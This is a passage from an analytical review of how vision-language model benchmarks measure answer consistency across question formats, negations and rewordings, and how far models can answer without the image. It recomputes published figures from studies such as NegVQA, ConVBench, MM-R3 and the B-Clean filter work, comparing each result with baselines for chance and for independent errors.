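VL-LCM depends on the probabilities a model gives its answers, not the share it gets right, so comparing 93.2% accuracy with a VL-LCM of .56, for example, is misleading. A model that gave every right answer a probability of .60, both in the multiple-choice list and in each yes/no question, would always answer correctly in both formats. Its VL-LCM would still be .60, because it was not fully confident in those answers.

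Joint yes/no accuracy doesn't have this problem, but it is a harder test than multiple choice. Four fair coin flips give the right pattern of one yes and three noes 6.25% of the time, compared with 25% for a guess among four options. The know-or-guess formula can correct both accuracies for chance.

| | Multiple choice, corrected | Joint yes/no, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.0, NegBench (COCO) | 91% | 51% |
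| Qwen3-VL-8B, ConBench | 69% | 16% |
| InternVL-3.5, MMMU | 44% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU | 40% | 18% |

The gaps on MMMU shrink by about a third and the others hardly change. Guessing is therefore a small part of the explanation.

The larger difference is that choosing from a list only requires ranking the right option first. If the model in the chair example gives the four options "yes" probabilities of .95, .85, .70 and .60, with six the highest, it would correctly pick six from a list. But it would answer "yes" to all four if asked about each one separately. To get the yes/no questions right, the model must also put the right option above its threshold for "yes" and all the wrong ones below it, even though each question mentions only one option.

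Sterz and colleagues also asked about each option separately and found signs of badly placed thresholds. Their questions had anywhere from zero to four correct options. On counting questions, GPT-4 rejected all four options 86% of the time when none was correct, but accepted all four only 20% of the time when all were correct. For LLaVA-1.6, the figures were 0% and 92%. GPT-4 leaned towards "no" and LLaVA-1.6 towards "yes", as the expression view would predict. Correcting the lean might not restore the right answers, though. LLaVA-1.6 may have said yes to every option because it couldn't tell how many objects there were.

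A partial test would be to take the option with the highest probability of "yes" for each question and see how often it is the right one. If that matched the model's multiple-choice accuracy, the yes/no answers would contain the same ranking, and the threshold for answering "yes" would be the main problem. Gu and colleagues do not report this figure, and the probabilities in their two published MMMU examples are often tied at 0 or 1, so they can't be ranked.

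### Ordinary errors across several questions

Four yes/no questions also give a model four chances to make a mistake. If InternVL-3.0's errors on NegBench's COCO questions were independent, an accuracy of about 86% on each option would produce its joint accuracy of 54.1%. The team doesn't report accuracy on single yes/no questions for the multiple-choice benchmarks, so the model's actual accuracy on each option is unknown. By the counting argument, it can't have been above 88.5%.

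Accuracy on single yes/no questions would need careful interpretation, because a model that always says no is right 75% of the time when one option in four is correct. InternVL-3.5's joint accuracy of 26.5% on MMMU means that it got at most about 82% of the single yes/no questions right, which is not far above 75%.

The accuracy of single yes/no answers is available for NaturalBench. A model passes the joint test there if it answers both questions about an image correctly, so the baseline is the square of its accuracy on single answers.

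| | Single yes/no accuracy | Joint yes/no accuracy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.0 | 79.8% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.0% | 57.1% | 57.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.8% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 65.0% | 37.2% | 42.2% |

For the first three models, the drop from the first column to the second is almost exactly what independent errors would cause, though Gu and colleagues read the drop as support for their finding that consistency lags well behind accuracy. InternVL-3.5 and the other four InternVL and Qwen models released after Qwen-VL-7B-Chat are also within 1.5 points of this independent-error baseline. Only Qwen-VL-7B-Chat and the two LLaVA models fall clearly below it.

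So the evidence for a separate problem comes from comparing the two formats, not from the joint scoring. The same model ranks options well but judges them badly one at a time.

### Errors that are not contradictions

The joint test counts two kinds of failure as inconsistent that are not always contradictions.

A model that answers no to all four numbers of chairs has made a mistake, but its answers don't contradict each other, since there could be some other number of chairs, such as seven. The yes/no prompt leaves out the fact that one of the four options must be right. The model's earlier multiple-choice answer doesn't strongly commit it to that option either, because that prompt required a letter. A careful person might also pick the most likely of four doubtful options, then say no when asked about it alone.

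A model that accepts two options contradicts itself only if the options exclude each other, as "six chairs" and "five chairs" do. NegBench's options are statements about which objects are present or absent, and "there is a dog" and "there is no bicycle" could both be true of one photograph. A model that accepts both when the photograph does show a bicycle has misread the image but has not contradicted itself.

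Substantial contradictions remain after these exclusions. One MMMU question asks how many chiral centres, a type of asymmetric atom, the morphine molecule has, with the options 4, 5, 6 and more than 6. Qwen3-VL-8B picked the correct answer, 5, from the list. When asked about each option alone, it gave 4, 5 and 6 each a probability of 1, so no threshold for a yes makes its answers compatible. InternVL-3.5 also picked 5 from the list but then rejected every option, which is merely a mistake. The published overconfidence rates don't separate mutually exclusive options from others, so the share of true contradictions is unknown.

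### Prompts, cut-offs and odd options

Some of the gap may come from what each format asked for. The multiple-choice format required only a letter, while the yes/no format required the model to answer and state the probability that its answer was correct. Language models often state probabilities crudely, and most of the values in the published examples are 0 or 1. If the model says yes to a wrong option with a stated probability of 1, *J* for the right option becomes zero, even though the model's internal probability for that yes might have been only .6.

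The wording of the instructions affects these models' scores even when the questions stay the same. Gu and colleagues measured Qwen3-VL-8B's group accuracy on NaturalBench at 25.3%, about ten points below the figure Abhinandan and colleagues obtained with the question in its usual place. With differences that large between testers, a ranking based on one prompt could easily change with another.

The 0.5 cut-off errs in the opposite direction. Because *J* is a geometric mean, a high probability for the right option can make up for failing to reject a wrong one. A model that says yes to six chairs with probability .9 and to five chairs with probability .7 accepts both, but it passes because its *J* is √(.9 × .3) = .52. A model whose four answers are all right always passes, since both factors are then above .5. The reported joint accuracies are therefore somewhat too high, and the true gap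 is, if anything, larger.

Some options also make poor yes/no questions. Another MMMU item shows unusual growths on a mountain papaya and asks for the cause, with the options "Abiotic", "Confused", "Biotic" and "Normal". Eight of the nine models in the published example chose "Biotic", the correct answer. A yes/no question about whether the answer is "Confused" has no clear meaning, and a model needs to see the full list to tell that the question is about living and non-living causes. Using the other options in this way isn't exploiting a cue in any objectionable sense. Nobody has counted how many MMMU questions are like this, but the 54.1% on NegBench can't have the same explanation, because its options are complete statements about the photograph.

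Human results give some indication of how much difficulty the format adds. Sterz and colleagues had people answer questions with exactly one correct option, then questions where they had to work out how many options were correct. When only one option was correct, people were less accurate in the second format. Their accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on counting, from 96% to 87% on spatial order, and from 92% to 74% on details that VLMs tend to get wrong. They saw all the options together, which gave them an advantage over a model that sees one at a time.

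### Stronger models

VL-LCM tested no frontier model, and the additional questions take much longer to run. Gemma-3-12B needed 3.4 seconds for an average MMMU question in the usual format and more than three and a half minutes for the yes/no versions.

The closest evidence from commercial models is in DARE. The table compares ordinary multiple choice with separate yes/no questions, for items with exactly one correct option.

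| | GPT-4, list | GPT-4, one at a time | Gemini 1.5 Flash, list | Gemini 1.5 Flash, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 46% | 16% | 56% | 18% |
| Spatial order | 53% | 28% | 72% | 40% |
| Culture | 78% | 58% | 84% | 63% |
| Details that VLMs get wrong | 54% | 20% | 70% | 64% |

The two columns for each model come from different sets of questions, and each yes/no figure is based on only about 50 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance. The drops of 30 to 38 points on counting are too large to be chance, and far larger than the six points that people lost. So the gap between formats in 2024 was not limited to small open models. But both of these models are now more than two years old, and neither had the long written reasoning that current models use.

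The same test would be even harder for a current model that scores 89% on MMMU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. If its errors were independent, it would have to answer about 98.8% of the yes/no questions correctly to match its multiple-choice score. If it answered 95% of them correctly, it would get all ten right for only 60% of the original questions.

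## Equivalent, entailed and negated questions about one image

A tester can also keep the image and ask a second question whose answer follows from the answer to the first. Such pairs test logical consistency most directly, because some combinations of answers are contradictory.

### Four relations between questions

Suppose a photograph shows a white cup on a table, to the left of a plate.

| Relation | First question | Second question | Contradictory answers |
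|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Is the cup to the left of the plate? | Is the plate to the right of the cup? | One yes and one no |
| Entailment | Is there a white cup? | Is there a cup? | Yes, then no |
| Negation | Is there a cup? | Is there no cup? | Two yeses or two noes |
| Symmetry | Is the cup next to the plate? | Is the plate next to the cup? | One yes and one no |

If two questions are equivalent, the answer to either determines the answer to the other, whereas entailment works in only one direction. An image that shows a white cup must show a cup, but an image that shows a cup might show a blue one. A symmetric relation, such as "next to", still holds when the two objects swap places in the sentence, while "left of" does not. Random yes/no answers would contradict each other half the time under equivalence, negation and symmetry, but only a quarter of the time under entailment,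 so scores for different relations aren't directly comparable.

What a question entails also depends on its answer. *Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman, 2023) therefore treats each question and its answer as one statement. If the answer to "What is the color of the horse?" is "white", the answer to "Is the horse brown?" must be "no". But a "no" to the second question doesn't imply "white" for the first, because the horse could be black.

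### Early tests

Hudson and Manning (2019) generated the questions in *GQA* from scene graphs, which list the objects in a photograph with their attributes and relations. If there is a red apple to the left of a white plate, their program can derive that the plate is to the right of the apple. For each question a model answers correctly, their consistency score measures the model's accuracy on the questions entailed by that answer. The best model, MAC, scored 81.6% on consistency and 54.1% on overall accuracy. People scored 98.4% and 89.3%.

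MAC's consistency score is higher than its 71.2% accuracy on yes/no and two-way questions, so MAC was more likely to answer a question correctly if it had answered a related one correctly. But the score doesn't isolate visual understanding, because a model that received the questions without the images scored 68.7% on consistency.

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, derived yes/no questions from ordinary VQA items by rule. If the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", the model should answer yes to "Is this a bathroom?" and no to "Is this a kitchen?" After answering the original question correctly, three models gave the implied answer 72.5–75.0% of the time overall. They did so for 73–81% of equivalent questions, such as the bathroom one, but only 42–50% of questions about an excluded alternative, such as the kitchen one. After counting correctly, they rejected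 the next number up only 22–35% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, a model that correctly counted one bird would often also answer yes when asked if there were two.

In the published examples, the correct answer is "no" for the excluded alternatives and "yes" for the other kinds of question, so a bias towards "yes" would produce much of this pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues add that numbers were common in the training answers but almost absent from the training questions, so the models had little exposure to questions containing numbers.

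Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, had people write sets of related questions that require common sense, such as whether a pizza is vegetarian and whether it has pepperoni on it. A standard model answered 60.0% of the questions correctly and got every answer right in 26.1% of the sets. The team calls the second figure "perfect consistency", but it is joint accuracy. The sets averaged about 3.5 questions. If the model's errors were independent, it would get about 22% of three-question sets and 13% of four-question sets fully right, so the low joint score isn't evidence of inconsistency beyond what its error rate would produce.

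Jimenez, Russakovsky and Narasimhan (2022), in *CARETS*, used GQA's scene graphs to fill in question templates that test several relations separately. The table shows the results for LXMERT, generally the strongest of the six models they tested, with the square of its accuracy as the independence baseline.

| Change to the question | Accuracy | Both answers right | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | 67.8% | 61.9% | 46.0% |
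| Order of the listed items swapped | 63.3% | 51.0% | 40.1% |
| Broader or narrower term ("jacket", "clothes") | 85.7% | 77.5% | 73.4% |
| Negated | 52.3% | 17.0% | 27.4% |

Consistency fell below the baseline only for negation. LXMERT gave opposite answers to a question and its negation in 28.1% of pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if its errors were unrelated. It usually gave the same answer to both questions in a pair such as "Are there any apples?" and "Are there no apples?" The second question is slightly ambiguous in English, since people sometimes answer "no" to mean that there are none. This ambiguity can't explain much of the result, because people gave opposite answers in 88.5% of pairs. After training on similar questions, LXMERT did so in 90.5%, so the original model had probably seen too few of them.

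The same benchmark also includes pairs of questions that use antonyms, such as whether a table is short and whether it is long. These pairs are a less strict test of consistency, because a table of ordinary length is neither, so answering no to both can be consistent.

Tascon-Morales and colleagues tried to reduce contradictions during training. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on 2,000 labelled pairs to infer which answers imply which others, and it reached about 79% accuracy. They then added a penalty for violations. If the model gives probability *π*₁ to an answer and *π*₂ to a second answer that the first implies, the penalty is

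−(1 − *π*₂) log(1 − *π*₁) − *π*₁ log *π*₂.

Suppose a model is 90% sure that a pizza is vegetarian but only 20% sure that it has no meat. The penalty is about 3.3. If the second probability rises to 90%, the penalty falls to about 0.3. Training with this penalty raised LXMERT's consistency from 76.2% to 78.8%, while its accuracy stayed at about 75%.

The team also tried reversing the second answer in every pair that BERT classified as contradictory. Consistency rose to 87.6%, but accuracy fell to 65.8% because the original answer was often correct.

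### Reworded questions and altered images

*MM-R3*, the benchmark by Chou and colleagues, measures whether a model gives similar answers when the wording or the picture changes but the content should not. It has three tasks:

- **Rephrasing.** GPT-3.5 wrote three new versions of each question, for a total of 3,516 questions about 760 images.
- **Restyling.** A program redrew 1,332 photographs of places in four styles, including a mosaic and greyscale, and the model described each place in two sentences.
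- **Missing context.** The team covered an object in each of 1,500 photographs with three different masks and asked what was behind the mask.

An answer counts as accurate if it contains the reference answer word for word. Two answers count as consistent if a language model scores their similarity in meaning above 0.7. The team also gave each model the same image and question four times to measure how much its answers vary by chance.

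| Task | Model | Accuracy after the change | Consistency on identical repeats | Consistency after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | GPT-4o | 47.0% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Rephrasing | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.4% | 86.8% | 58.3% |
| Rephrasing | BLIP-2 | 25.1% | 100% | 48.2% |
| Restyling | GPT-4o | 16.3% | 96.7% | 79.6% |
| Restyling | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13.7% | 75.9% | 53.4% |
| Restyling | BLIP-2 | 13.0% | 100% | 38.4% |
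| Missing context | GPT-4o | 51.7% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| Missing context | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 55.3% | 68.1% | 45.2% |
| Missing context | BLIP-2 | 27.9% | 100% | 82.4% |

GPT-4o's answers disagreed in about 15% of comparisons when the question stayed the same, and rewording the question raised this to 39%. For hidden objects, its answers disagreed in 40% of comparisons even when nothing changed, so most of its inconsistency there was random variation. People who tried 100 of the hidden-object items named the object correctly 66% of the time but were 95% consistent.

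Chou and colleagues conclude that accuracy and consistency don't always occur together. When asked about hidden objects, for example, BLIP-2 often gave the same wrong answer for every mask. The restyling scores are weaker evidence because the accuracy measure is very strict. In one example the reference answer is "kindergarden", so a description of a "kindergarten" would be marked wrong.

The results also can't show that a highly accurate model contradicts itself, because no model was highly accurate. More than half of GPT-4o's answers to reworded questions were wrong, so disagreement in 39% of comparisons is unsurprising. The disagreement expected from accuracy alone can't be calculated exactly, because two wrong open-ended answers may or may not match. But GPT-4o's wrong answers matched each other 47% of the time, so its errors were far from random.

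### Negated questions

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *NegVQA*, tested negation on a much wider range of images than CARETS. They took multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, including MMMU, and had GPT-4o insert a negation. For example, "Who wrote this book?" became "Who did not write this book?" They kept the correct option and one wrong option from each original question, so the wrong option became the correct answer. The benchmark has 7,379 such questions.

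The 20 open models scored an average of 29.7 points lower than on the original two-option questions. The last column below gives a rough estimate of how often each model ignored the negation, assuming that a model either handles "not" properly or answers as if the word weren't there.

| | Original | Negated | Estimated share with "not" ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2% | 72.7% | 23% |
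| Molmo-72B | 87.5% | 74.5% | 17% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8% | 57.2% | 41% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.3% | 40.3% | 70% |
| Molmo-1B | 80.7% | 32.2% | 79% |

On the negated questions, Molmo-1B and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which is hard to explain unless they usually answered the original question. A model that ignores "not" scores worse on negated questions as its vision improves, because it more often picks the person who did write the book.

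The scores also limit how often the models could have contradicted themselves. A model contradicts itself when it picks the same option for both versions of a question, which makes exactly one answer right. Qwen2-VL-72B must have done this on at least 19.5% of the pairs, the difference between its two scores. If it had been 92.2% accurate on both versions, it could have done so on at most 15.6%. Its high accuracy on the original questions therefore made it look more consistent than it was, as the separation view predicts.

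Faulty questions can explain only a small part of the drop. The team checked 100 negations and found 97 correct. People answered 89 of 100 negated questions correctly, and nine of their 11 errors were on questions that required specialist knowledge. A more likely cause is too little training on negation, since only 1.1% of the conversations in LLaVA's fine-tuning data contain the word "not". The models also had to answer immediately with a letter, so the results don't show how well a model would do if it wrote out its reasoning first.

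### ConVBench

Jing and colleagues released the most recent of these benchmarks, ConVBench, in July 2026. It has 686 images with two questions each, in six categories. For most categories, the team searched a set of captioned photographs for words such as "mirror" for difficult counting and "clock" for time. For spatial questions, they required at least five objects in the image. GPT-4.1 then wrote a yes/no question and an indirect question with two options, and people checked both against the image. For the commonsense category, the team took existing questions and had a model write a matching yes/no question for each.

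The instructions to GPT-4.1 also include the earlier example of the batter. The direct question is about the hit, and the indirect one is about the ball's direction.

The benchmark's two scores are robust accuracy, which is the same as joint accuracy, and consistency, which is the share of pairs with both answers right or both wrong. We can use them to calculate the accuracy on single questions, which equals the joint accuracy plus half the share of pairs with exactly one right answer. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that is 45.9% plus half of 37.8%, or 64.8%. The last column gives the consistency expected at that accuracy if errors were independent.

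| | Single-question accuracy | Joint accuracy | Consistency | Expected consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 72.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 61.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.8% | 45.9% | 62.2% | 54.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 56.4% | 34.5% | 56.1% | 50.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.1% | 32.8% | 53.3% | 50.7% |
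| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 63.7% | 39.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 56.6% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | 23.3% | 4.4% | 62.1% | 64.2% |

All four commercial models were more consistent than they would be if their errors were independent. GPT-4.1 got exactly one answer right in 23% of pairs, which is a lot for a user who relies on it, but less than the 29% expected from its error rate on single questions. This is probably partly because some images are harder than others, so errors fall on the same pairs. GPT-4.1 may also have an advantage because it wrote most of the questions and proposed their answers.

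LLaVA-1.5-13B scores far below its baseline. It may contradict itself unusually often, or it may do much better on one question format than on the other, which would also leave many pairs with only one question answered correctly. The team doesn't report accuracy for each format, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's results show a flaw in the consistency score. Its accuracy of 23.3% is far below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, so the grading program probably failed to recognise many of its answers. Those answers count as wrong, and two wrong answers count as consistent, so a model that never gave an answer the program could recognise would score 100% on consistency.

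Two readable wrong answers can also contradict each other. Wrong answers to strictly equivalent yes/no questions always agree, because each is the opposite of the truth, but wrong answers to other questions may not. If a photograph shows six chairs and a model answers "five" to one question about their number and "seven" to another, the rule would treat the pair as consistent because both answers are wrong.

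The categories give little sign that a particular kind of reasoning causes extra contradictions in the two strongest models.

| | GPT-4.1 | Expected | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and intentions | 84.1% | 76.4% | 78.4% | 76.4% |
| Time | 79.6% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 80.2% |
| Spatial layout | 80.6% | 72.4% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Stage of an action | 71.8% | 73.1% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
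| Commonsense | 59.4% | 62.3% | 72.3% | 68.2% |
| Difficult counting | 85.0% | 67.4% | 74.0% | 73.1% |

Most categories have only about 100 pairs, so differences of several points could be chance. The only clear difference is in counting, where GPT-4.1 was more consistent than expected. Both models are slightly above the baseline on spatial questions, the category closest to the example of the cup and the plate.

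### Whether the pairs are really equivalent

A language model wrote many of these questions, and a faulty pair can make the model being tested look inconsistent even when it has answered both questions sensibly. To check the pairs, Ribeiro and colleagues showed people the original question and its answer without the image, then asked them to answer the derived question. This is a good test because people don't need the image if the relation is purely logical. They gave an answer for 99% of the derived questions and were right on 97% of those. For unrelated questions about the same image, they gave an answer only 13% of the time.

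Many ConVBench pairs would probably fail this test by design. GPT-4.1 was instructed to write pairs in which one answer is difficult to infer from the other without the image. In one published pair, the questions are whether a clock shows that it is afternoon, and whether the time is closer to lunchtime or midnight. The second answer would be "lunchtime" at both eleven in the morning and two in the afternoon, but the first would change from "no" to "yes". In another pair, the questions are whether a baseball player is signalling with a raised arm, and whether the player is ready to catch or communicating with teammates. A player could raise an arm to catch a ball.

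Human checking makes it more likely that both reference answers are correct for the image. If they are, a model that gets one question right and the other wrong has made a real mistake. But two correct answers can state related facts about a photograph without being logically equivalent. For example, a model that says it is not afternoon, and also says it is closer to lunchtime, has misread the clock but has not contradicted itself.

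The record of the checking is also unclear. Jing and colleagues report that people accepted 389 pairs, corrected 150 and removed 147. These add up to 686, the stated size of the finished benchmark, but removing 147 pairs should have left 539. If the removed pairs are still included, about a fifth of the benchmark is unreliable.

For *MM-R3*, people judged 93% of a sample of rephrasings equivalent to the original question. If the other 7% are faulty, up to 14% of comparisons between two rephrasings involve a faulty one. GPT-4o's consistency was about 25 points lower on reworded questions than on identical repeats. Even if every comparison involving a faulty rephrasing produced a false disagreement, at least 10 points of that drop would remain. In the same check, people judged only 86% of the restyled images equivalent, which makes the restyling scores harder to interpret.

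### Repeating an answer and reversing it

A model that answers yes to every yes/no question is always consistent on reworded pairs and contradicts itself on every negated pair. A weaker tendency to repeat answers would raise the score on reworded pairs and lower it on negated ones, as in LXMERT's results. The share of pairs for which LXMERT answered both questions correctly was 16 points above the baseline for rewording and 10 points below it for negation. Good performance on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence of logical reasoning unless the same model also reverses its answer when a question is negated.

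Contradictions exceed the rate expected from ordinary errors mainly when the model must reverse its answer. LXMERT's results on negation show this against a baseline, and *NegVQA* shows a similar failure in newer and larger models. Ribeiro and colleagues' tests of excluded alternatives fit the same pattern. On equivalent and entailed questions, the better models contradict themselves no more often than their errors on single questions predict, and usually less often. This supports the convergence view for those relations, although ConVBench's pairs are only loosely equivalent.

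There is less evidence on symmetry and on relations such as "left of". *GQA* includes questions that swap the two objects but combines them with others in one score, and ConVBench's instructions exclude simple relations between two objects. Neither benchmark shows how often a VLM's answers place the cup to the left of the plate and also the plate to the left of the cup. The strongest models in any of these tests are GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and neither was tested on negation, so it is unknown whether "not" still causes extra contradictions in models that score about 90% on MMMU-Pro.

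## Correct answers given without the image

Rewording a question, negating it or swapping its objects leaves the photograph unchanged, so a model can pass all of those tests without using the photograph. For example, the model described earlier answers as if cups always stand to the right of plates, so it never contradicts itself about them. If 85% of the photographs in a test show that arrangement, the model answers every question about it correctly on those photographs and incorrectly on the rest. Its joint accuracy on three such questions is therefore also 85%, far above the 61% expected if its errors were independent.

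None of those correct answers shows that the model grasped where the cup was. A model that reads "left of" from a photograph must change its answer when the objects change places, and this one never does. A tester has to change the picture or remove it to reveal this failure. NaturalBench changes the picture by using paired images, which is why text-only GPT-3.5 did no better than chance on it. Removing the picture is simpler because it works on any existing benchmark.

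### Six benchmarks without their images

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Three were general (MMMU-Pro and the video tests Video-MMMU and Video-MME), and three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA). Both conditions used the same prompts, which referred to an image and, in most cases, told the model to select exactly one answer.

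The mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Each model's average score was 70–80%. Average scores for the benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks at the high end.

A model told to select an answer can't easily decline, so these scores don't show whether it noticed that the image was missing. The team tested that separately by asking 200 open questions about absent images, with no further instructions. On average, the models described visual details without any sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When the team added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models confidently described missing images 90–100% of the time.

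Answers given without the image are consistent only if the wording of the question strongly suggests one scene. When Gemini 3 Pro was asked what language an unseen newspaper was in, it answered Spanish, but with less thinking time it answered Chinese. A model that always assumes the same textbook case will avoid the contradictions that come from inventing a different picture in each session.

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks in this comparison when it was told that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two, which is too lopsided to be chance. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model acting as if it had an image exploits hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing openly. That may be right, but the guessing prompt also asked for a written reason,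 so the warning wasn't the only difference between the two conditions. Either way, benchmark designers who ask models to guess in order to find questions that don't need the image will miss some of them.

Some of the patterns are specific to particular benchmarks. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which suggests the model had been trained on similar or identical questions. All prompts in the main experiment named the benchmark.

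In the most extreme case, the team fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter text-only model Qwen2.5-3B on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. This strongly suggests that ReXVQA's answers can be inferred from the text of its questions. The result is only weak evidence about how the frontier models reached their answers, because the small model had been trained on the benchmark's own training questions.

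### How much of the blind accuracy is luck

The mirage score counts lucky guesses as retained accuracy. On yes/no questions, a model with 75% accuracy would keep two-thirds of it by guessing at random without the image.

Chance also affects the team's strongest claim, that accuracy without images exceeded the extra accuracy that images brought in every pairing of a model with a benchmark. The team published the number of correct answers without images for nine pairings, so the claim can be checked. The last column below subtracts the accuracy expected by chance. This is 25% for MMMU-Pro, which the team says has four options per question, and 20% for the other two benchmarks, which it says have five.

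| | With images | Without | Added by images | Blind accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 28.1 | 22.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 18.4 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MMMU-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 36.4 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.1, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 21.7 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 65.9% | 49.2% | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MedXpertQA-MM | 77.8% | 37.9% | 39.9 | 17.9 |
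| GPT-5.1, MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 17.7 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MicroVQA | 63.5% | 44.9% | 18.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, MicroVQA | 68.8% | 32.1% | 36.7 | 12.1 |

GPT-5.1 answered 829 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions correctly without images. That is 22.9 percentage points above chance, while adding images raised accuracy by 28.1 points. After subtracting chance, images therefore contributed more than the text alone, the opposite of the claim. The same is true for Gemini 3 Pro on all three benchmarks. On two of them, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA, images contributed more even without subtracting chance. The claim may be based on separate runs with slightly different results.

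MMMU-Pro's standard version has ten answer options. If the team used that version, the chance level was 12.8%, which would put GPT-5.1's blind accuracy 35.1 points above chance. The claim would then hold for GPT-5.1, but still not for Gemini 3 Pro.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, tested nine open models on the ten-option version, without written reasoning. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, scored 51.3% with images and 33.0% without. If chance is 10%, it scored 23.0 points above chance without images and gained another 18.3 points with them. For seven of the nine models, the margin above chance without images was larger than the gain from adding them. With Yue and colleagues' chance level of 12.8%, the two are about equal for most of the models.

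So a substantial part of these scores doesn't depend on the images, but it isn't always the larger part. With four options, the know-or-guess formula estimates that GPT-5.1 could answer about 31% of MMMU-Pro questions without guessing when given only the text, and 68% when also given the images. The 31% is still high for a benchmark whose makers had removed questions that text-only models could answer.

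### The B-Clean filter

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean to compare models on questions that need the image. Every model first answers the whole benchmark without images. The filter drops each question that any model got right, and the models then answer the rest with images. The table shows accuracy with images before and after filtering.

| | MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730 kept) | MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000 kept) | MicroVQA (240 of 1,042 kept) |
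|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 65.5% → 41.1% | 61.5% → 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% → 68.2% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 63.5% → 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% → 72.8% | 77.8% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Lucky guesses could account for much of the 75% of MMMU-Pro that the filter removed. If three models guessed independently among four options, the filter would remove 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of any benchmark, even if the text gave no clues to the answers. A slightly more realistic assumption is that all three models know the same 30% of the answers from the text and guess the rest, which matches their average blind accuracy. The filter would then remove about 70% of the questions, more than half of them because of lucky guesses. With ten options, guessing alone would remove about 27% of the benchmark.

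Results on the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions are good evidence that the models use images. All three models had failed all of these questions without the images, but they answered 67–73% correctly with the images. Guessing again would give about 25%.

The results on MicroVQA are much worse. With the images, the three models scored 15–23% on the remaining questions, where guessing would give 20%. They may have been unable to read the microscope images. The filter may also have raised the share of faulty questions. Models rarely match a wrong answer key, with or without the image, so the filter keeps most questions that have one.

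The team also reports that the models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places, finishing 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. On sets of about 400 to 500 questions, gaps that small could easily be due to chance.

### A verdict on models or on benchmarks

*AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), an essay replying to the study, argues that blind accuracy reveals a flaw in the benchmarks, not in the models' vision. It also notes that Goyal and colleagues had already measured the effect in the first VQA dataset. Marcus, by contrast, concludes that the study supports long-standing doubts about whether VLMs see well.

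The essay is right about what the experiment measures, and the models' results on the filtered MMMU-Pro questions suggest that they can often read the images. But by the same argument, the full benchmark score doesn't prove visual understanding. If a model can answer a question without the image, its correct answer with the image is no evidence for or against that understanding.

On other questions, models rarely answer correctly without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models on 540 images with questions from 21 public benchmarks, including tests of reading charts and documents. The models answered 40–69% of these questions correctly with the images and 5–9% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote four harder questions about each image, and accuracy on those without the images was similarly low. The six models are much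 smaller than GPT-5.1, so their weaker general knowledge may explain part of the contrast. But 5–9% is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the format of the questions and answers evidently matters too.

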